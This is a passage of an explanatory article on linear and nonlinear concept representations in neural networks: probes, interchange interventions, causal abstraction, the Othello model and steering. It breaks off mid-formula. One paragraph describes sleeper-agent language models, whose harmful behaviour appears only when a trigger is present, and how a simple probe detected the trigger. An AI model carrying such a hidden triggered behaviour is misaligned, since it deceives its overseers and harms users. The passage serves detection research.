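# Linear and Nonlinear Representation of Concepts in Neural Networks, and What It Means for Causal Abstraction

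## Activations, probes and interventions

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the computations inside a neural network. Researchers want to know which concepts a network represents, where it represents them, and whether later steps depend on them. A concept can be as simple as "this word is a verb" or "these two objects are the same". Many of the field's methods rely on the linear representation hypothesis, which assumes that each concept occupies a straight line or a flat slice of the network's internal space. Considerable evidence supports this hypothesis, but researchers have also found concepts that networks encode in other ways. Those cases cause problems for methods that test an explanation of a network by copying parts of its internal state from one run into another.

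### Activation vectors and directions

A neural network computes in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies it by learned weights, usually applies a simple nonlinear function, and passes the result on. The transformer, the architecture behind current language models, does this for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its input, so it has one list of numbers for each layer and token position. Each list is called an activation vector, and its entries are the neurons of that layer. BERT-base, an early transformer language model, has 12 layers and activation vectors of 768 entries.

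In a transformer, the vector at a given position after any layer equals the token's initial encoding plus everything the layers so far have added to it (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). This running total is called the residual stream, and interpretability researchers often look for concepts there.

An activation vector with 768 entries is a point in a 768-dimensional space, but two dimensions are enough to show the main ideas. In a network with only two neurons, every activation vector is a point in a plane, with the value of neuron 1 on the horizontal axis and the value of neuron 2 on the vertical axis. A direction is an arrow from the origin. Projecting a point onto a direction means drawing a perpendicular from the point to the arrow's line and measuring how far from the origin it lands. For an activation vector *h* and an arrow *u* of length one, this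 signed distance is the dot product *u*·*h* = *u*₁*h*₁ + *u*₂*h*₂. The arrow's line is a one-dimensional linear subspace. Larger spaces also contain planes and higher-dimensional subspaces through the origin, and projecting onto a plane gives two numbers instead of one.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) built a network of this size in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*. It takes two truth values, *p* and *q*, written as 1 or 0, and outputs whether both are true. Its weights rotate the point (*p*, *q*) by 20 degrees around the origin, and the network outputs True when the activations of the two neurons add up to more than 1.8.

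| *p* | *q* | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Projection onto an arrow at 20° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.34 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | −0.34 | 0.94 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 1.28 | 1 |

Neither neuron's value equals *p*. Neuron 1 comes closest, but when *p* is true its value is 0.94 or 0.60, depending on *q*. The projection onto the tilted arrow equals *p* in every row, and the projection onto the arrow at right angles to it equals *q*. A feature is a variable whose value the activation vector carries, and a concept is a feature that people can name. Here the features *p* and *q* lie along separate directions, neither of which is a neuron's axis.

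There is often no reason for the individual entries of an activation vector to correspond to concepts. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points out that rotating a set of word embeddings and applying the reverse rotation to the weights that follow leaves the model's behavior unchanged, but changes what each entry of the embeddings means. The residual stream can be rotated in the same way. In layers that apply a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, the axes are special, which encourages features to line up with neurons, though many do not. Researchers regularly find polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated concepts.

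One explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than the vector has dimensions. The features' directions overlap slightly, so one active feature looks like weak activity in others. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this in small networks, where the directions of five rarely active features formed a pentagon in two dimensions. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models.

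### Reading a feature and using it

Researchers usually look for a feature by training a probe, a small model that predicts the feature's value from activation vectors. They run the network on many labelled inputs, record the vectors at one layer and position, fit the probe on some of them and score it on the rest. A linear probe for a yes-or-no feature projects the vector onto a direction and predicts yes if the result exceeds a threshold.

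Simple probes can be surprisingly accurate. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on "sleeper agents", language models with a harmful behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. The experimenters took the average activation vector for prompts in which the model answers yes to a question such as whether it is doing something dangerous, subtracted the average for prompts in which it answers no, and used the difference as the probe's direction. Projections onto this direction separated triggered from untriggered inputs with a score above 99% (on a scale where 50% is chance), although none of the prompts used to find it contained the trigger. The experimenters' explanation was that the two kinds of input lie so far apart in activation space that many directions would separate them. That makes triggered inputs easier to detect, but it also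 makes the probe's success weak evidence about how the model works, since the particular direction may have no special role.

A probe can succeed in predicting a feature from an activation vector even if the network does not use that feature. Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) lists this among the method's main limitations, because the probe is a separate model from the network under study. The probe may have detected something correlated with the feature, as word frequency is with part of speech, or the feature may be left over from earlier processing and unused by later layers. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) adds that networks can encode linguistic properties incidentally, so a high probe score does not show that the task requires them.

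Another difficulty is that a powerful enough probe can compute the concept itself. For example, a large enough probe could learn to detect dogs from the raw pixels of a photograph, because the pixels contain all the information needed. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that an arbitrarily powerful probe measures the mutual information between the activations and the concept, so its success shows only that the information is present in some form. One common safeguard, due to Hewitt and Liang, is to train the same kind of probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real ones. If the difference is small, the probe's success is weak evidence about the representation. This helps with probes that are too powerful, but it doesn't show whether the network uses the feature.

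Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found that within a single network, probes can read information the network doesn't use and can fail to read information it does use. They trained a vision transformer to count black shapes on a grid, and it reached 100% accuracy. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches, treats each patch as a token, and adds one summary token called CLS. Huang and Chang trained linear probes to predict the count from each kind of token. They also copied activation vectors from one image's run into another's to see whether the answer changed.

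By the middle layers, a probe could read the count from the summary token with over 90% accuracy, but copying that token's vector changed the answer only in the final layers. The shape tokens showed the reverse pattern. In the middle layers, probes recovered little of the count from them, but when Huang and Chang took the vector for one shape from an image with two shapes and used it to replace the vector for the same shape in an image with one, the network's answer changed from 1 to 2. In the final layers, a probe could read the count from the shape tokens with over 90% accuracy, but copying their vectors did not change the answer.

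The experiments used one small model and artificial images, and in some tests with three or four shapes the copied vectors moved the answer towards the other image's count without reaching it. Huang and Chang suggest, as a preliminary explanation of the mismatch, that the middle layers are still moving information from the shapes into the summary token, so later additions outweigh a change made to that token too early. Because the probes were linear, their low scores could also mean that the shape tokens carry the count in a form no linear probe can detect.

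To find out whether the network uses a feature, researchers have to intervene by changing the activation vector *h* during a run and observing the output. For example, they can delete a feature by replacing *h* with *h* − (*h*·*w* / ‖*w*‖²)*w*, where *w* is the probe's direction. This removes the component of *h* along *w*, and if the network then does worse at its task, it was using something in that component. Barez and colleagues warn that an unchanged output is harder to interpret, because the network may hold a second copy of the same information elsewhere. Deletion also doesn't show what the feature was doing. Researchers can learn more by replacing the feature's value with a different one and comparing the result with a prediction, but this requires a hypothesis precise enough to predict the result.

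### A causal model of a small task

Such a hypothesis takes the form of a causal model: a graph of named variables, with a rule for each that computes its value from the variables that feed into it. The standard example in this literature is hierarchical equality, a task that psychologists have long used to study reasoning about relations. The input is four objects, *x*₁ to *x*₄, and the correct answer is the truth value of

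(*x*₁ = *x*₂) = (*x*₃ = *x*₄).

The answer is True if both pairs match or neither does. So (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are True, and (A, B, C, C) is False.

An obvious algorithm solves this task with two intermediate variables. *Y*₁ records whether *x*₁ equals *x*₂, *Y*₂ records whether *x*₃ equals *x*₄, and the output *Z* records whether *Y*₁ equals *Y*₂. Another algorithm could carry the identity of *x*₁ forward and leave every comparison to the last step. It would give the same answer on every input, so testing a network on ordinary inputs cannot show which of the two it implements.

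An interchange intervention can do this using two inputs. The network or algorithm processes the base input, and the source input supplies a replacement value for one variable. The example below adapts one from *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025), using letters instead of shapes.

| Run of the algorithm | Input | *Y*₁ | *Y*₂ | Output *Z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | (A, A, B, C) | True | False | False |
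| Source | (C, A, B, B) | False | True | False |
| Base, with *Y*₂ from the source | (A, A, B, C) | True | True | **True** |

On the base input the algorithm outputs False because only the first pair matches. On the source input it also outputs False, because only the second pair matches. If we run the algorithm on the base input but overwrite *Y*₂ with its value from the source before the last step, both intermediate variables are True, so the output is True. Both inputs give False on their own, so a network could not output True by copying the source's final answer. The algorithm that carries *x*₁ forward has no variable *Y*₂ to overwrite, so it gives no such prediction.

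The same operation on the network is to run it on the base input and replace part of an activation vector with the value that part had on the source input. (Huang and Chang's copying of tokens was an operation of this kind, and many papers call it activation patching.) If the chosen part really plays the role of *Y*₂, the network should now output True. Researchers repeat this for many pairs of base and source and report the interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA:

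IIA = (swaps after which the network gives the output the causal model predicts) / (all swaps tried).

When the source is always the same as the base, the swap changes nothing, and IIA is the network's ordinary accuracy. On hierarchical equality, guessing gives about 50%. The causal model is a causal abstraction of the network when interventions on the network always have the same effects as the matching interventions on the causal model. When IIA is below 100%, it measures how close this relation is to holding.

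### Which part to swap

All this requires knowing which part of the activation vector to copy. Geiger and colleagues also built a network for hierarchical equality by hand, in which four neurons of the first hidden layer represent *Y*₁ and the other four represent *Y*₂. With three possible objects, there are 81 inputs and 6,561 ways to pair a base with a source, and swapping those groups of neurons gives the predicted answer for every pair.

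A network that has learned the task from examples comes with no such guide. Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained one that solved hierarchical equality perfectly, then searched for neurons that behaved like *Y*₁ and *Y*₂. In the first layer, the best groups from a brute-force search reached an IIA of only 0.60, and another choice of whole neurons reached 0.73. When they instead swapped values along rotated axes, using distributed alignment search (DAS) to learn the rotation, the IIA rose as high as 1.00. These results are the best of three runs, measured on the same data used to train the rotation, so they are somewhat inflated. But the same search for the rival algorithm, which carries *x*₁ forward, never exceeded 0.55 in any layer, so the method could not fit just any hypothesis.

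The two-neuron network shows why rotation matters. Suppose the base is (*p*, *q*) = (0, 1), the source is (1, 1), and we want to replace the base's *p* with the source's. A causal model of "*p* and *q*" predicts True, since *p* becomes true and *q* already was. Copying neuron 1 from the source changes the base's activation vector from (−0.34, 0.94) to (0.60, 0.94). The sum is 1.54, below the threshold of 1.8, so the network outputs False. From this test alone, one would conclude that the network does not represent *p* as a separate variable.

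Swapping along the tilted arrow *u* instead means taking away the base's projection and putting in the source's:

*h*_new = *h*_base + (*u*·*h*_source − *u*·*h*_base) *u*.

The result is (0.60, 1.28), which sums to 1.88, and the network outputs True, as predicted. Both tests used the same network and differed only in the choice of what counts as a part.

The rotation works here because *p* lies along a straight line, which causal abstraction does not require. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) sets out three views of how networks encode information: in individual neurons, in linear subspaces, or in arbitrary nonlinear forms. Swapping neurons is enough on the first view, and swapping subspaces is enough on the second. Geiger and colleagues accept that rotations suffice for their own framework if the linear representation hypothesis is true, but that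 some features will need nonlinear maps if it is not. With the wrong axes, the two-neuron network appeared to lack a variable that it had, and a better rotation corrected the mistake. For a feature that lies along no line or plane, there may be no better rotation, so methods that swap subspaces could miss it.

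## What it means for a concept to be linearly represented

Researchers use the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" for several different claims: that a concept has its own direction in activation space, that a linear probe can read it, or that adding a vector can change it. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) counted 5 papers using the phrase by the end of 2022 and 612 by December 2025. Many of these papers assume the hypothesis to justify a method and never test it. A concept can satisfy one version and fail another, so it matters which one a method relies on.

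### Five versions

The classic version concerns differences between vectors. In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues noticed that in a language model's word vectors, "queen" minus "king" is roughly the same as "woman" minus "man". In general, a feature has its own direction *v* if switching it on, with everything else about the input unchanged, always moves the activation vector the same way:

*h*(on) − *h*(off) = α*v*, with α > 0.

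The size of the step, α, can vary from one pair of inputs to another, but its sign can't.

Some features may need more than one number. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) credits Bolukbasi and colleagues with the linear subspace hypothesis, on which all the information about a concept lies in a linear subspace. If Π*h* is the projection of *h* onto that subspace, then

Π*h* is enough to recover the feature, and *h* − Π*h* carries no information about it.

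The subspace can have any number of dimensions. The whole activation space always meets this condition, so the claim is informative only if the subspace is small enough to exclude other features.

A third version describes the whole activation vector as a sum:

*h* = *b* + *x*₁*w*₁ + *x*₂*w*₂ + … + *x*ₙ*w*ₙ.

Each feature has a fixed vector *w*ᵢ, the number *x*ᵢ gives its strength, and *b* is a constant. Superposition occurs when *n* exceeds the number of dimensions. A 2024 note by Chris Olah of Anthropic, *What Is a Linear Representation? What Is a Multidimensional Feature?*, defines linearity by two properties. Networks combine features by adding their vectors, and they express a feature's intensity by scaling its vector. Vectors in a plane can be added and scaled as easily as vectors on a line, so a linear feature can have several dimensions. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) cite Olah's note for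 this point in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*.

The sum version depends heavily on which features are on the list. Suppose a network stores the sequence 2, 1, 7 by adding one vector for each number. It would store 2, 7, 1 as the same vector and could not learn to reverse sequences, as Zhang and McCoy (2026) point out in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*. Giving each number-and-position pair its own vector would solve this, but 20 numbers and six positions make 120 pairs. Zhang and McCoy propose that networks instead build the vector for "1 in second place" by multiplying every entry of a vector for 1 by every entry of a vector for second place, and then add up the vectors for all the pairs in the sequence. They tested this on small networks that copy or reverse six-number sequences. When they replaced the network's internal state with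 an approximation of this form, the output was correct 99.97% of the time. The approximation is still a sum, so the example counts only against a list of features that omits position.

Linear readability is what a linear probe tests. For a yes-or-no feature, it requires a direction *w* and a threshold such that

*w*·*h* + *b* > 0 exactly when the feature is present.

Linear control, or steering, requires a vector *v* that changes the output in the right way when someone adds it during a run:

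P(concept | *h* + *cv*) rises with *c*, and P(unrelated concept | *h* + *cv*) stays the same.

Control is the only one of the five that depends on the later layers of the network.

### Four test cases

A binary concept satisfies all five versions of linear representation if a network stores it by adding either *v* or −*v* to the activation vector, all other features are at right angles to *v*, and later layers use the concept.

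The exclusive-or of two bits is true when exactly one of them is true. Write each bit as +1 or −1, and suppose a layer has two neurons that store one bit each. The activation vector is then one of the four corners of a square. The exclusive-or is true at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and false at (1, 1) and (−1, −1). For a linear probe to give a positive score at both true corners, we need

*w*₁ − *w*₂ + *b* > 0 and −*w*₁ + *w*₂ + *b* > 0,

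and adding these gives 2*b* > 0. For it to give no positive score at the false corners, we need

*w*₁ + *w*₂ + *b* ≤ 0 and −*w*₁ − *w*₂ + *b* ≤ 0,

and adding these gives 2*b* ≤ 0. Both can't hold, so no linear probe classifies all four corners correctly, even though each bit on its own is easy to read.

The exclusive-or has no direction either. Making it true requires adding (−2, 0) or (0, −2) at (1, 1), but (2, 0) or (0, 2) at (−1, −1). No single vector works at both corners, which also rules out linear control. Subtracting averages, as in the probe for sleeper agents, gives the zero vector, because the true corners and the false corners both average to (0, 0).

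A network can make the exclusive-or linear by computing the product of the two bits in a third neuron. The product is −1 exactly when the exclusive-or is true, so a probe can read the exclusive-or from that neuron. The same concept can therefore be nonlinear in one layer and linear in the next. In hierarchical equality, for example, the answer is the opposite of the exclusive-or of *Y*₁ and *Y*₂, so a layer that holds only *Y*₁ and *Y*₂ along separate directions does not yet represent the answer linearly.

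Suppose the seven days of the week sit at evenly spaced points on a circle. As an example of tokens at different scales, suppose two tokens *t*₁ and *t*₂, each +1 or −1, are encoded along the same line, with *h* = (*t*₁ + 0.1*t*₂)*u*.

| Case | Own direction | Own subspace | Sum of vectors | Linear readability | Linear control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary concept | Yes | Yes, a line | Yes | Yes | Yes |
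| Exclusive-or of two bits | No | No, the plane also holds both bits | Only the bits have vectors | No | No |
| Day of the week, on a circle | No | Yes, a plane | Yes, with one vector per day | Yes for "is it Monday?", no for the day's number | No fixed vector moves every day forward by one |
| Second token, at a smaller scale | Yes, but the first token has the same one | No, the line also holds the first token | Yes, with parallel vectors | No | Yes |

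In the last row, the four values of *h* along the line are −1.1, −0.9, 0.9 and 1.1. The second token alternates between −1 and +1 across these values, so no threshold can separate the two cases. But adding 0.2*u* changes the encoded second token from −1 to +1 without changing the first, whatever the first token is. If later layers can decode the line, the second token is controllable without being linearly readable.

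### Some features or all of them

A single nonlinear feature refutes the linear representation hypothesis only if the hypothesis covers every feature. *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* (Smith, 2024) distinguishes a weak form, in which some or many of the features a network uses are directions in its activation space, from a strong form, in which all or the vast majority are. Smith considered the weak form well supported and the strong form much more speculative, since finding many linear features doesn't show that the rest are linear.

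Lee and colleagues restate the strong form as covering all features, so a single exception would refute it. Smith's version covers only the "vast majority" of features, so a critic also has to show that exceptions are common. When a reader asked what would count as evidence against the strong form, Smith pointed to the finding that language models represent days of the week on a circle, but noted that someone could rescue the hypothesis by adding complications or defining "feature" more vaguely. In a later review of the post, Smith wrote that the title should have said the strong hypothesis *is* wrong.

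Smith objected most firmly, however, to the combined claim that networks work entirely with directions and that each direction has a single meaning a person could understand. The directions could exist without being meaningful to people, like a counter inside a program's loop. Smith also argued that a network may have some knowledge without any activation that stands for it. A chess network might move knights correctly through many small circuits working together, with no feature for the rule. It would then make no sense to ask whether the network represents the rule linearly.

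### Reading and steering with different arrows

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, gave the most developed mathematical account of how direction, readability and control fit together. They call these the subspace, measurement and intervention notions. Their account concerns the last step of a language model, which turns an activation vector into probabilities for the next word. The model has a vector λ for the text so far and a vector γ(*y*) for each word *y* it could produce, and

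P(*y*) is proportional to exp(λ·γ(*y*)).

Park and colleagues define a concept by pairs of words that differ only in that concept, such as "king" and "queen". Two concepts are causally separable if they can vary independently. Gender and English-versus-French are separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English-versus-French and English-versus-Russian are not separable.

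Suppose γ("queen") − γ("king") is a positive multiple of some vector γ_W, as is the difference for every other male–female pair. Dividing the two words' probabilities cancels everything except

log [P("queen") / P("king")] = λ·(γ("queen") − γ("king")) = αλ·γ_W.

So a direction γ_W shared by the word pairs is automatically a linear probe for the concept, and it can be cleaner than a trained probe. If French text were disproportionately about men, a trained probe could reflect that correlation, but γ_W would not.

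Steering adds a vector to λ, and γ_W is usually the wrong one to add. Suppose the word vectors are "king" (0, 0), "queen" (1, 0), "roi" (1, 1) and "reine" (2, 1), so the gender direction is (1, 0) and the French direction is (1, 1). Adding (1, 0) to λ raises the log-odds of both "queen" and "roi" over "king" by 1, so it also shifts the model toward French. Adding (1, −1) raises the log-odds of "queen" over "king" by 1 and leaves those of "roi" over "king" unchanged. To change one concept alone, the steering vector has to be at right angles to the reading directions of all the concepts separable from that concept.

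Park and colleagues connect a concept's reading and steering directions with a causal inner product. An inner product is a rule for measuring lengths and angles, such as the ordinary dot product. Theirs has the form *u*·*Mv*, with the matrix *M* chosen so that separable concepts are at right angles. They prove that, if there are enough separable concepts to span the space, multiplying a concept's reading direction by *M* gives its steering direction.

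To find *M* without listing every concept, Park and colleagues assume that the value of a randomly drawn vocabulary word for one concept is independent of its value for a separable one. They then set *M* to the inverse of the covariance matrix of the word vectors. For the four words above, this gives the matrix with rows (4, −4) and (−4, 8). Multiplying it by the gender direction (1, 0) gives (4, −4), which is the correct steering direction, (1, −1), at four times the length. This choice of *M* is not unique, because the theory leaves one free number per dimension. Park and colleagues had no principle for choosing these numbers, so they set them all to 1.

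Training doesn't determine the angles between concepts, so we can replace the dot product with another inner product. If we apply an invertible matrix *A* to every word vector and the matching inverse transformation to the text vector λ, every probability stays the same but the angles change. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) uses this to describe the causal inner product as a change of coordinates. In the new coordinates, the ordinary dot product is the right one, and text vectors and word vectors share a single space.

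The theory covers only the final layer, while Lee and colleagues note that experiments usually find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers. In any layer, adding α*v* to *h* raises the projection *v*·*h* by α‖*v*‖², so steering along *v* changes the reading of a probe with that direction, but this doesn't guarantee a change in the output. The original definitions also require a concept to have an opposite. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) extends them to concepts such as "is an animal".

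A more serious objection concerns the evidence that separable concepts are at right angles. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2024), in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, found near-right angles almost everywhere, including where they should not occur. Random vectors in a high-dimensional space are almost always nearly perpendicular. In the 4,096 dimensions of the LLaMA-2 model that Park and colleagues studied, the cosine of the angle between two random vectors is typically about 1/√4096, or 0.016, where 0 means a right angle. Multiplying by the inverse covariance can also push vectors towards right angles, whether or not the concepts are separable.

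The theorems still hold despite this objection, but near-perpendicular concepts are much weaker evidence for them than they seemed. A better test would be whether inseparable concepts, such as English-versus-French and English-versus-Russian, are clearly *not* perpendicular, or whether steering directions computed with *M* work better than ones computed without it.

### Whether the hypothesis can be tested

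The weak form is close to impossible to refute. Whenever someone finds a nonlinear feature, a defender can reply that it wasn't one of the features the hypothesis meant. Lee and colleagues conclude that the question "is the linear representation hypothesis true?" has no definite answer until someone names a model, a location in that model, a feature and a dataset. They then split the claim in two. A feature is linearly represented if there is a linear map *W* and a constant *b* such that

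the average over the dataset of ℓ(*Wh*(*x*) + *b*, *y*(*x*)) ≤ ε,

where *y*(*x*) is the feature's true value on input *x*, ℓ is a penalty for wrong predictions and ε is the tolerated error. If ℓ just counts mistakes, some linear probe must reach an accuracy of at least 1 − ε. The network *uses* the representation if a specified intervention on it changes the output as the feature's new value predicts. Huang and Chang's vision transformer shows why both parts are necessary.

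Whether a linear probe succeeds can depend on how the feature is defined. Lee and colleagues describe probes that Nanda and colleagues trained on a network that predicts moves in the board game Othello. Probes for whether a stone was black or white were 62–75% accurate, while probes for whether it belonged to the player about to move reached 99%. A stone's colour depends on the exclusive-or of whose stone it is and whose turn it is. If the dataset contained only positions where Black moves next, the two features would be identical, and a probe for colour should do just as well. Similarly, the exclusive-or of two bits becomes linearly readable if the bits are never both true. With true coded as 1 and false as −1, *x*₁ + *x*₂ + 1 > 0 is then correct for the three remaining cases.

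Lee and colleagues list the days of the week among the counterexamples to linear representation. But seven points on a circle pass their test if the feature is "which of the seven days is it?", since a linear probe can pick out each point, and fail only if the feature is the day's number. Their definition makes each claim testable, but even when a feature passes, the test can miss a shape that matters for steering. Under this definition, a finding about one layer of one model is also weak evidence about the next model, so a general claim needs a pattern across many such cases.

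Yao and colleagues argue that these claims also fail to state which representations count as the same. Suppose a probe and a steering vector are both (1, 1), and we stretch the horizontal axis tenfold, adjusting the rest of the network so that its behaviour doesn't change. The steering vector becomes (10, 1), and the probe has to become (0.1, 1) to give the same readings as before. The two were identical and are now about 79 degrees apart. It is still true that the probe reads the feature and that the steering vector has the same effect, but it is no longer true that they point in the same direction.

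Yao and colleagues treat the hypothesis as a family of claims that differ in which changes of coordinates preserve them. Any invertible linear map preserves subspaces and their dimensions. Only rotations, reflections and uniform rescaling preserve angles, and rescaling changes lengths. Claims preserved under more changes are stronger. Researchers can also switch between claims without noticing. Yao and colleagues give the example of Arditi and colleagues' study of how language models refuse requests. In one experiment, Arditi and colleagues added a vector to the activations, so its length mattered. In another, they removed the activations' component along the vector, so only its direction mattered. Both experiments worked, and they reported both as evidence for a single refusal direction.

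A network's design limits what we can claim about its representations. Transformers use attention, which compares "query" and "key" vectors to decide how information moves between tokens. In standard attention, any invertible linear change to the keys, with a matching change to the queries, leaves the model's behaviour the same, so what the model computes doesn't determine the angles between keys. Yao and colleagues accept that these angles are facts about the particular network that training produces, but argue that anyone drawing a more general conclusion from them should first show that they stay the same across training runs.

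## Evidence that concepts are represented linearly, and explanations of it

The first evidence came from word vectors. In an analogy test, which is based on a pattern that Mikolov and colleagues noticed, researchers subtract the vector for "man" from the vector for "woman", add the vector for "king", and check whether the word vector closest in direction to the result is the one for "queen". GloVe, a set of word vectors that Pennington and colleagues built in 2014 from counts of which words occur near each other, got about 75% of one such test right, but less than 30% of BATS, a larger test that Gladkova and colleagues published in 2016. Lee and colleagues conclude that scores depend on the word vectors, the test and the kind of relation. Some relations seem to have a direction of their own and others don't, so a test's average score partly reflects which relations its designers chose.

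### The Othello dispute

The best-known case in a transformer involves the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board, and a player who encloses a line of the opponent's discs between two of their own flips them. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was only a list of the squares played, so the training data included neither the board nor the rules. After training, the network's top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time. The error rate was still only 0.02% on games that began with one of the four possible opening moves when all such games were left out of training, which rules out simple memorisation.

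Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time in every layer, compared with about 27% on an untrained network with random weights. Nonlinear probes, which were small two-layer networks, had an error rate as low as 1.7%. They were wrong about 25% of the time on the untrained network, so their accuracy on the trained network didn't come from the probes alone. Li and colleagues concluded that the network had a representation of the board, but not a linear one.

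*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) uses the same trained network and relabels the discs as "mine" if they belong to the player about to move and "yours" otherwise.

| Probe | Labels | Accuracy, first layer probed | Accuracy, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 62.2% | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear | Black, white, empty | 63.4% | 98.7% |
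| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 90.9% | 99.6% |

About half of the squares are empty in an average position, so a probe that recognised every empty square but guessed the colour of the others at random would score about 75%. The linear probes in the first row may therefore have learned almost nothing about colour. Li and colleagues' linear probes did slightly better, at just under 80%. Colour poses the exclusive-or problem again, because the direction that means "mine" stands for black on one turn and white on the next.

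Tracking ownership suits the task because whether a move is legal depends on which discs are the player's own. The rule is the same for both players, so the network can use one calculation on every turn. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) makes the same point and reports nearly identical accuracies, from 90.8% to 99.5%. It also found that a linear probe worked on a network with only one layer.

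Nanda and colleagues also tested whether the network uses these directions. To change a disc from "yours" to "mine", they added the "mine" direction to the activation vector at each layer. They then counted the errors in the network's top predictions, including both moves that would be illegal on the edited board and legal moves the network missed. The average was 2.72 errors without the edit. Adding the direction reduced it to 0.10, about the same as the 0.12 from Li and colleagues' method, which used the nonlinear probe and several steps of gradient descent. Adding the "empty" direction to erase a disc left even fewer errors, 0.02 on average.

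The network's representation of the board only partly explains its behaviour. From about the middle of the game, the network often computed the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where probes could decode the full board correctly. Nanda and colleagues suggest that it has a simpler method for positions with few empty squares. Editing the board representation still changed the network's predictions in these positions, so it seems to use both the representation and the simpler method.

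Li and colleagues were right that the network encodes colour nonlinearly, but they had looked for a feature that the network had little need to store. Nanda and colleagues call this the danger of "projecting our preconceptions". They also give an example in which the right label is less clear, a hypothetical network that calculates gravity and has a neuron that stores the square of the distance between two objects. We could call this a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance. The second may be more natural, since the force depends on the square.

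Any exception to the linear representation hypothesis could be excused by claiming that the probe was trained on the wrong label. In Othello, the new label had independent support, because the rules of the game gave a reason to expect it and editing the activations along the new directions had the predicted effect. Without such support, we learn little about the network by finding a label that a linear probe can predict.

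### Directions in language models

Researchers have since found linear structure for many concepts in much larger models. Lee and colleagues list sentiment, truthfulness, political perspective and refusal, among others. In a 2024 study on that list, Gurnee and Tegmark used linear probes to read the latitude and longitude of places and the release dates of books from the activations of LLaMA-2 and Pythia models. The probes' performance stopped improving about halfway through the network. Predicting these numbers is a more demanding test than separating two groups, because a linear probe can only succeed if the activation vectors lie roughly in order along a line.

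A probe can only look for concepts that someone has already thought of. Sparse autoencoders avoid this limitation because they train without labels. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns a large dictionary of vectors and rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few of them. Researchers then try to work out what each dictionary vector stands for from the inputs that activate it. In 2024 Templeton and colleagues used this method on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and found a vector that stood for the Golden Gate Bridge. When they increased its strength, the model wrote more about the bridge. Other vectors stood for deception, flattery and security vulnerabilities in code.

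This is good evidence for the weak form of the hypothesis, because the researchers found the features without choosing them in advance and changed the output by changing one of them. It can't support the strong form, because sparse autoencoders are designed to treat features as linear, both when they read an activation vector and when they rebuild it, as Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) point out in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*. An autoencoder would therefore describe a network in terms of directions even if the network also used other kinds of encoding.

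Even perfect separation along a direction may not show which concept the direction represents. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) compared 200 maths problems with 200 trivia questions of similar length in Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model. Projecting the model's activations onto the difference between the two groups' averages separated the groups perfectly, matching a probe that used all 1,024 dimensions. But a classifier given only which words each question contained scored 0.99, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The direction could therefore represent reasoning, as some earlier work had proposed, or just mathematical vocabulary.

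Nabi then repeated the test on a version of the model after reinforcement learning. The probe still separated the groups perfectly, but the cosine between the old and new directions was only about 0.45. Two random directions in this space typically have a cosine of about 0.03, so the new direction was related to the old one but far from identical. The experiment used one small model and 400 questions, and didn't test whether either direction affects the output. Still, it gives a reason to check whether a direction found in one version of a model has moved before applying it to the next.

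### Why training might produce linear features

Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, argue that linear structure follows from how language models learn to predict the next word. They simplify language by assuming that each text determines the values of some yes-or-no concepts and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" determines royalty but not gender. Together, the values of all the concepts determine exactly one next word, such as "king" or "queen". As in Park and colleagues' account, the network gives each word a probability proportional to exp(λ·γ).

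Their first argument concerns texts that leave gender open. Write Δ₁ for γ("queen") − γ("king") and Δ₂ for γ("woman") − γ("man"). The log-odds of "queen" over "king" are λ·Δ₁, and those of "woman" over "man" are λ·Δ₂. If the network has learned the same odds for both pairs, then

λ·Δ₁ = λ·Δ₂, so λ·(Δ₁ − Δ₂) = 0

for every such text. The two differences are therefore identical as far as these texts are concerned, and any remaining difference between them is at right angles to all the text vectors. The argument is simple, but its assumption is strong. "The nurse said that" and "the mechanic said that" both leave gender open, but they make "she" and "he" likely to different degrees. Jiang and colleagues accept that the condition is too strict for real language.

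Their second argument doesn't need it. Suppose λ_F comes from a text that settles gender as female and λ_M from one that settles it as male. The first should make "king" impossible and the second should make "queen" impossible, so training tries to reduce

exp(−λ_F·Δ) + exp(λ_M·Δ)

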